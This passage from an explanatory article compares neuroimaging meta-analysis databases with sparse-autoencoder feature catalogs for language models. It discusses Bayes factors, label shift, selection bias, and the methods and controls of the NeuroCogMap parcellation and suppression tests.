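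People easily find patterns in such material. In the BERT study, at least one of the two judges saw a pattern in 52 percent of the sets of random sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a study that used sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. Researchers can guard against this by testing labels on new text and by running the same analysis on a randomized network. Neuroscientists have no equivalent of the randomized network, because they cannot randomize the connections in a living brain.

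Related observations make both kinds of data look more precise than they are. If a legal feature's 8,000 correct activations all came from 20 contracts, the effective sample would be closer to 20 than to 8,000. Catalog builders can reduce this problem by counting documents instead of tokens, much as Magielse and colleagues merged the experiments in each study.

Feature catalogs can record zeros, which is a major advantage because researchers can count them instead of estimating their number, as Samartsidis and colleagues had to do for BrainMap. But public pages omit most of the zeros, so researchers can count them only by rerunning the scan or obtaining the full record.

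Complete records also don't prevent selective reporting. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical of the rest of the dictionary. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) checked several claimed parallels between brains and language models and concluded that one, a code in which activity rises steadily with the size of a number, resulted from selection bias.

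Researchers can rerun a scan on new text without recruiting volunteers. If a corpus has too few contracts, for instance, they can add 1,000 and measure a feature's recall on them. A neuroscientist who finds only a few studies of thirst has to wait for someone to conduct more.

Brain locations are more stable units of analysis than autoencoder features. The point (−37, 18, 18) refers to roughly the same place in every neuroimaging database, and removing half of the studies doesn't move it. Retraining an autoencoder on half of its text, or with a different random seed, may produce different features. A Bayes factor for a brain location can therefore be compared across databases, while one for a feature applies to a particular autoencoder.

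The contrast is less sharp when neuroscientists use a database to define the regions themselves. De la Vega and colleagues, for example, derived their nine frontal subregions from Neurosynth, so a different set of studies might have moved the boundaries. Similarly, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses more than 5,000 datasets to organize a language model's features into brain-style "parcels" and match them with cognitive abilities. Such an atlas can depend on the choice of datasets as well as on the autoencoder.

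### Correcting for a new setting

The posterior in a database or catalog applies to that collection's mix of subjects. To adapt it to another setting, a researcher can keep the Bayes factor and change the prior:

new posterior odds = Bayes factor × new prior odds

The Arabic-script feature from Bricken and colleagues' model is a convenient example because the concept was rare and they measured the feature's precision. Its Bayes factor was about 3,300 for any activity and about 38,000 for values above 5. Suppose someone uses the feature to find Arabic text at a help desk where only one token in 100,000 is in Arabic script:

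prior odds = 0.00001 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.00001

posterior odds = 3,300 × 0.00001 = 0.033

posterior probability = 0.033 / 1.033 ≈ 0.03

The feature's precision was 81 percent in the original corpus but would be about 3 percent here. The table compares this with a setting where Arabic is common.

| Setting | Share of tokens in Arabic script | Posterior, any activity | Posterior, value above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
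| Original corpus | 0.13 percent | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Help desk | 0.001 percent | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Multilingual forum | 10 percent | More than 0.99 | More than 0.99 |

Even with the higher cutoff, most detections at the help desk are wrong. A feature that works well in a catalog can therefore produce mostly false alarms in settings where its concept is much rarer.

The correction reuses the old Bayes factor, so it is valid only if P(activation | label) and P(activation | no label) are the same in both settings. Machine-learning researchers call this situation label shift, because only the frequency of the label changes.

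P(activation | label) changes when the same concept takes a different form. A legal feature that activates mainly on court rulings will have lower recall on a collection of contracts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) note that abstract features can appear differently in different contexts. They therefore tested features for answerability, a model's ability to recognize answerable questions, on several datasets.

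P(activation | no label) is even more likely to change, because "no label" covers every other subject. If the other text consists of several types k, each making up a share wₖ of it, then:

P(activation | no label) = Σₖ wₖ × P(activation | type k)

A change in these shares alters the sum, even if the feature behaves the same way on every type of text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes a feature in a Gemma 3 model for which this would matter. It is active on phrases such as "To do this, you must first…", whether the text explains a line of reasoning or gives directions to a place. Suppose a feature like this is active in 40 percent of reasoning passages, 20 percent of instruction manuals and 1 percent of everything else.

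| | Catalog's corpus | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals as a share of non-reasoning text | 2 percent | 50 percent |
| P(activation given no reasoning) | 0.0138 | 0.105 |
| Bayes factor for reasoning | 29 | 3.8 |
| Posterior from a prior of 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The prior is 0.05 in both settings, so the usual correction would leave the posterior at 0.60, when it should be 0.17. A researcher who had measured the feature separately on manuals could have recalculated the Bayes factor with the new shares.

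Neuroimaging data often violate the condition too. As the example of pain and fear showed, a laboratory that scans 64 people should not rely on a Bayes factor from studies that scanned 16. The choice of control also matters, because the database's contrasts may subtract activity that the new experiment leaves in, or the reverse.

For a language model, a researcher can check the corrected posterior by running the model on text from the new setting and labeling a random sample of the feature's activations by hand. If 60 of 200 activations fit the label, the posterior in the new setting is about 0.30, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.36 if the activations are independent. This check doesn't require a Bayes factor or the assumption that the two settings are alike. It doesn't measure recall, because the sample contains no text on which the feature was inactive.

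## Choosing the tasks by design

Meta-analytic databases and feature catalogs mostly reuse material that people produced for other purposes. A researcher can instead choose a set of tasks beforehand and record the full response to each, including weak activity.

### Scanning the same people on many tasks

The Individual Brain Charting project (IBC) scans a fixed group of 12 volunteers on as many different tasks as possible, all in the same laboratory. *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping* (Pinho, Amadon and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a basis for an atlas of brain function. *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, second release of high-resolution fMRI data* (Pinho, Amadon and colleagues, 2020) reported 25 tasks and 205 contrasts, described with 110 concepts from the Cognitive Atlas. The Human Connectome Project has many more volunteers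 but only 24 task conditions. IBC publishes its raw scans and the maps made from them, so users don't have to rely on tables of peaks.

*A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets* lists IBC alongside other datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | People | Task conditions | Scanning time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBC | 12 | 208 | 822 minutes |
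| MDTB | 24 | 47 | 320 minutes |
| Nishimoto | 6 | 103 | 162 minutes |

IBC's tasks deliberately overlap, so the same concept appears in more than one. In the preference tasks, for example, volunteers evaluate foods, paintings, faces and houses. A region that responds to how much people like the items in all four categories is probably tracking value rather than one kind of picture.

Some tasks also have closely matched conditions. In one, volunteers learn stories set on a fictional island, then judge whether one event happened before or after another, or west or east of it. Both judgments use the same stories and the same two buttons, so subtracting the brain activity during one from the activity during the other leaves less unrelated activity than a comparison with rest would. Earlier studies used real historical events, which volunteers may already have pictured in their own ways.

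This design avoids several biases of the coordinate databases. The same people perform nearly every task, and a researcher can apply one threshold to all the maps. Contrasts with no significant activation stay in the dataset, and an author's choice of words does not determine which activations count. *Individual Brain Charting dataset extension, third release for movie watching and retinotopy* adds that pooling studies mixes differences between mental processes with differences between people and scanning sites.

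Other biases remain, including the one from comparing strong pain with mild fear. Researchers also still have to choose the tasks, and Pinho and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier studies. The mix of tasks therefore still affects both the prior and the Bayes factor, as it does in BrainMap.

The small number of volunteers is another limit. Ten of the 11 people in the second release were men, and all were aged 26 to 40 when they joined. Even if a region responded to a task in all 12 members of such a group, the 95 percent interval for the share of similar people who show the response would extend down to about 74 percent.

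### Decoding complete images from unseen studies

Researchers can cover more people by pooling complete maps from many laboratories. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) pooled almost 7,000 maps from 30 studies, covering 837 volunteers and 196 experimental conditions. The team started from the raw scans, so every study went through the same processing.

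They labeled the maps with 19 terms, such as "visual", "faces", "right hand" and "language". A map could have several labels, because someone who looks at a face and presses a button uses both vision and a hand. In their decoder, simple classifiers first learned distinctions such as faces versus places, and a second set of classifiers then combined the results to predict whether each term applied.

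Varoquaux and colleagues tested the decoder by repeatedly holding out three whole studies and training it on the rest. It predicted the terms in the held-out studies better than Neurosynth and two standard classifiers. But it was more accurate on new volunteers from a study in its training data than on a new study, so it had partly learned the details of particular experiments.

The 30 studies also left gaps in coverage. *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* counts 45 combinations of the 19 terms in the published collection, and nine of those combinations had fewer than 30 maps. Maps of high-level mental processes were especially rare, and the decoder did poorly even at detecting when people were looking at digits.

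A decoder's map shows how much each voxel adds to the prediction once the decoder has taken the other voxels into account, not how selective the voxel is. Suppose two voxels are always active together, in 80 percent of face tasks and 20 percent of other tasks. Each has a Bayes factor of 4, but the decoder might use only one and leave the other blank on the map. It might also use a voxel just to subtract the effect of a button press. Varoquaux and colleagues therefore kept only voxels that both responded to a concept and helped to predict it.

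Menuet and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, used a much larger collection of maps from NeuroVault, a website where researchers can upload complete statistical images. They kept about 54,000 maps of individual volunteers and searched the accompanying descriptions for concepts from the Cognitive Atlas. After they added rules for synonyms and related concepts, they had 39,000 labeled maps and 106 concepts for training.

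They then tested a small neural network on about 6,500 maps from IBC. It beat chance on 92 percent of the 51 concepts they could test. Averaged across concepts, it placed a relevant concept among its top ten guesses 66 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. The table compares its AUC with those of two models trained on peak coordinates, using only the concepts each pair of models shared.

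| Older model | Shared concepts | Older model's AUC | New model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosynth | 23 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Topic model of Rubin and colleagues | 31 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the new model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test maps. The older models had also been trained on many more terms, and Menuet and colleagues acknowledge that these models might do better with a different vocabulary.

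The test was also not fully independent, even though IBC was an unseen study. IBC includes tasks copied from the Human Connectome Project, whose maps are in NeuroVault, so the network had already been trained on maps of other people performing some of the same tasks. Menuet and colleagues also used IBC to choose some of the network's settings, although they report similar results on other test data.

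These scores also do not give the probability that a label is correct. If four concepts apply to a map, at least six of the top ten guesses must be wrong.

Complete images keep information that peak tables lose, but NeuroVault still contains only what researchers chose to study and upload. The network learned some patterns that reflect how they design experiments. It recognized face-recognition tasks mainly by activity from pressing a button with the right hand. It also confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, because most experiments on emotion show faces. Menuet and colleagues expect it to do poorly on an experiment that conveys emotion through stories.

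More maps of the same tasks would not correct this. Menuet and colleagues recommend designing new ways to test each process instead of repeating the classic ones. Consistent labels would help too. "Working memory" was a common label in NeuroVault, but researchers applied it to such different contrasts that the network could not learn it from the original descriptions.

### How NeuroCogMap groups features by their response to tasks

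NeuroCogMap, a project from July 2026, applies a similar approach to language models. The team collected 5,683 papers on language models from major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 (*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*). From these papers, they extracted 45 capabilities, such as verification and ethical reasoning, and the test datasets used to measure them. They then reviewed the links between capabilities and datasets by hand.

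The choice of tasks therefore still depends on the literature. An ability that few researchers have tested is unlikely to be among the 45.

The team ran questions and their correct answers through three models, including Gemma 2 2B, and used existing sparse autoencoders to record feature values. They averaged each feature's values within each sentence of an answer, which produced a profile of how strongly the feature responded to thousands of sentences from different tasks.

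Before grouping the features, the team removed many of them. For the Gemma models, it required a feature to be active in more than 3 percent of sentences. It then calculated a "selectivity index" from the feature's values x:

G = 1 − (mean of |x|)² / (mean of x²)

For Gemma 2 2B, it kept the half of the features with the highest scores. The index is higher when a feature's activity is concentrated in a few sentences, but it takes no account of what those sentences are about. If a feature has the value v in a share p of sentences and 0 elsewhere, the formula becomes:

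G = 1 − p²v² / (pv²) = 1 − p

A feature active in a random 5 percent of sentences would therefore score 0.95. The index measures how rarely a feature is active, not how selective it is for a concept. The filter also removes the most broadly active features, so the remaining ones are not representative of the whole autoencoder.

The team then grouped features with similar profiles into "parcels", named after the regions of a brain atlas. The cost of putting a feature in a parcel was:

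cost = 1 − similarity to the parcel + 0.01 × average distance in layers

Suppose a feature in layer 10 has a similarity of 0.60 to a parcel in layer 20 and 0.55 to one in layer 10. Adding the distance penalty to each dissimilarity gives 0.50 and 0.45, so the feature joins the parcel in layer 10. The penalty is small enough that a parcel can still extend over several layers.

The team tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 parcels and chose 270 for Gemma 2 2B. Each option's score combined the quality of the clusters with a language model's ratings of how clear and distinct their descriptions were, so the choice depended partly on how easy the clusters were to describe.

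The team tested whether the parcels were stable by repeating the clustering with 16 combinations of settings. The average similarity between the results was 0.79, where 1 means identical parcels. But the repeats used the same tasks and autoencoder features, so they don't show whether different tasks would produce similar parcels.

A language model read the text that activated each parcel most and gave the parcel a name, such as "Contradiction Analysis" or "Wikipedia Fact Retrieval". Some parcels may respond to a dataset's subject or answer format rather than to an ability, just as Menuet and colleagues' network identified face tasks by the button press.

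To link parcels to capabilities, the team combined three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity:** how active the parcel was on the capability's datasets.
- **Intervention:** how much artificially raising or lowering the parcel's activity changed the probability of the correct answers.
- **Meaning:** how similar the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability were.

Activity and intervention counted equally towards a score based on the data, and similarity of meaning counted as much as that whole score. A parcel could therefore get a strong link partly because a language model had given it a suitable description.

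### What the related and unrelated controls establish

The team tested the links by comparing "related" parcels or capabilities with "unrelated" ones. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. Each range covers several comparisons among the top-ranked links. The number of pairs comes from the reported degrees of freedom, and the last column converts the t statistics, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

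| Test | Pairs | t statistic | Pairs that would differ in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of related and unrelated parcels on one capability | 46 | 2.75–4.02 | 66–72 percent |
| Activity of one parcel on related and unrelated capabilities | 41 | 5.43–8.82 | 80–92 percent |
| Effect of suppressing related and unrelated parcels | 35 | 2.75–3.92 | 68–75 percent |
| Effect of suppressing related and unrelated capabilities | 40 | 2.76–3.46 | 67–71 percent |

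All these differences were significant at P ≤ 0.01, but many individual links could still point the wrong way.

Only the second test comes close to measuring selectivity, because it compares one parcel's activity across capabilities. The first test is forward inference. It compares different parcels on the same capability, so a parcel that was highly active on every task would score well.

Even the second test does not give a Bayes factor, because it compares average activity instead of how often a parcel is active. For example, one parcel could have the value 20 on every arithmetic sentence and 10 on every other sentence. Another could have the value 200 on 10 percent of arithmetic sentences and 5 percent of others, and be inactive on the rest. Both average 20 on arithmetic sentences and 10 on others. A value above 15 in the first parcel would identify arithmetic perfectly, but activation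 of the second has a Bayes factor of only 2 for arithmetic.

The choice of controls can also exaggerate selectivity. The team compared related capabilities with ones that had low relevance to the parcel and left out those in between. Suppose a parcel is active on 60 percent of arithmetic examples, 55 percent of examples for 14 similar capabilities, such as logic and programming, and 10 percent for the other 30. Its Bayes factor for arithmetic is 6 when the controls are those 30, but about 2.5 when they are all 44, weighted equally. Lieberman and Eisenberger's comparison of pain with selected rivals had the same problem.

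The tests were only partly separate from the data that produced the links. When comparing activity, the team used held-out examples "where available", but such examples can still come from datasets that helped produce the links. This is an easier test than holding out whole studies, as Varoquaux and colleagues did.

The suppression tests are more circular because the team had already used suppression to help decide which parcels were related to a capability. The team doesn't state in the Methods that the later tests used different examples. If the tests used the same ones, parcels that had a large effect by chance would be more likely to count as related and would then appear to confirm the link.

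In a separate test, a language model read each parcel's description and predicted which parcels would be most active on examples from 40 held-out datasets. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.21 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative methods. The descriptions therefore help predict parcel activity on new datasets, but only weakly.

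To compare its parcels with the human brain, the project again relies on a pooled database, Neurosynth. It describes each of 100 cortical regions by that region's Neurosynth associations with 123 terms, so Neurosynth's sampling biases carry over to the human side of the comparison.

### Contribution and selectivity

If suppressing a brain region or model feature makes a behavior worse, and a suitable control intervention does not, that region or feature probably contributes to the behavior. Counting activations cannot show this. Varoquaux and colleagues note that evidence about what a region does in people has traditionally come from brain injuries and invasive studies. In a language model, researchers can change a feature directly and run the same question again.

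NeuroCogMap suppresses a parcel by subtracting a multiple of each of its features' directions from the model's activity. In the team's notation, the new activity is:

h′ = h + γ Σ m W

W is a feature's direction, m is the highest value the feature reached in the data, and γ is −1 for suppression. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the most closely related parcels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens by 1.08, compared with 0.17 for unrelated parcels. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a token fell by about 66 percent for the related parcels and 16 percent for the unrelated ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the corresponding falls were about 10 and 3 percent. There was no significant difference in some of the tests that suppressed whole capabilities in these two models.

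Part of the effect may come from the method, which subtracts a feature's highest value at every token, even where the feature is inactive. This can push the model into a state it would not normally reach. Features with higher maximum values also have more subtracted. Related parcels tend to be more active, so suppressing them may do more damage for that reason alone. Comparing them with unrelated parcels that had equally large amounts subtracted would address this, but the Methods describe no such matching.

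The team also increased the activity of individual parcels to see whether the model's answers moved toward each parcel's described function. For each question, the team used the best result from several intervention strengths and left out answers that did not change. Both choices make the intervention look more successful.

The results on social bias are more convincing because the team chose the strength of the adjustment on one set of questions and tested it on another. Adjusting up to six parcels in Gemma 2 2B raised the average share of unbiased answers from 58.3 to 84.5 percent across four sets of questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the results ranged from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 3.6.

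These parcels can clearly affect biased answers in the smaller model, but that does not make them selective for bias. Suppressing the primary visual cortex would disrupt reading, for example, but it would also disrupt recognizing faces and many other tasks that depend on sight.

To find out whether a contribution is selective, a researcher must also measure the effect on other tasks. The table shows how much accuracy might fall after suppressing two imaginary parcels.

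| Task | Parcel A | Parcel B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 points | 30 points |
| Translation | 28 points | 2 points |
| Summarizing | 31 points | 1 point |

Both parcels contribute to arithmetic, so testing only arithmetic could not distinguish them. Only Parcel B's contribution is selective among these three tasks, and adding a fourth task might change that conclusion.

A selective unit may also contribute little to the task it is selective for, as in Weiskopf's distinction between predictive and functional inference. This doesn't matter for detecting legal text. But anyone trying to stop the model from giving legal advice needs a feature that contributes to that behavior, and has to check what else changes when the feature is suppressed.
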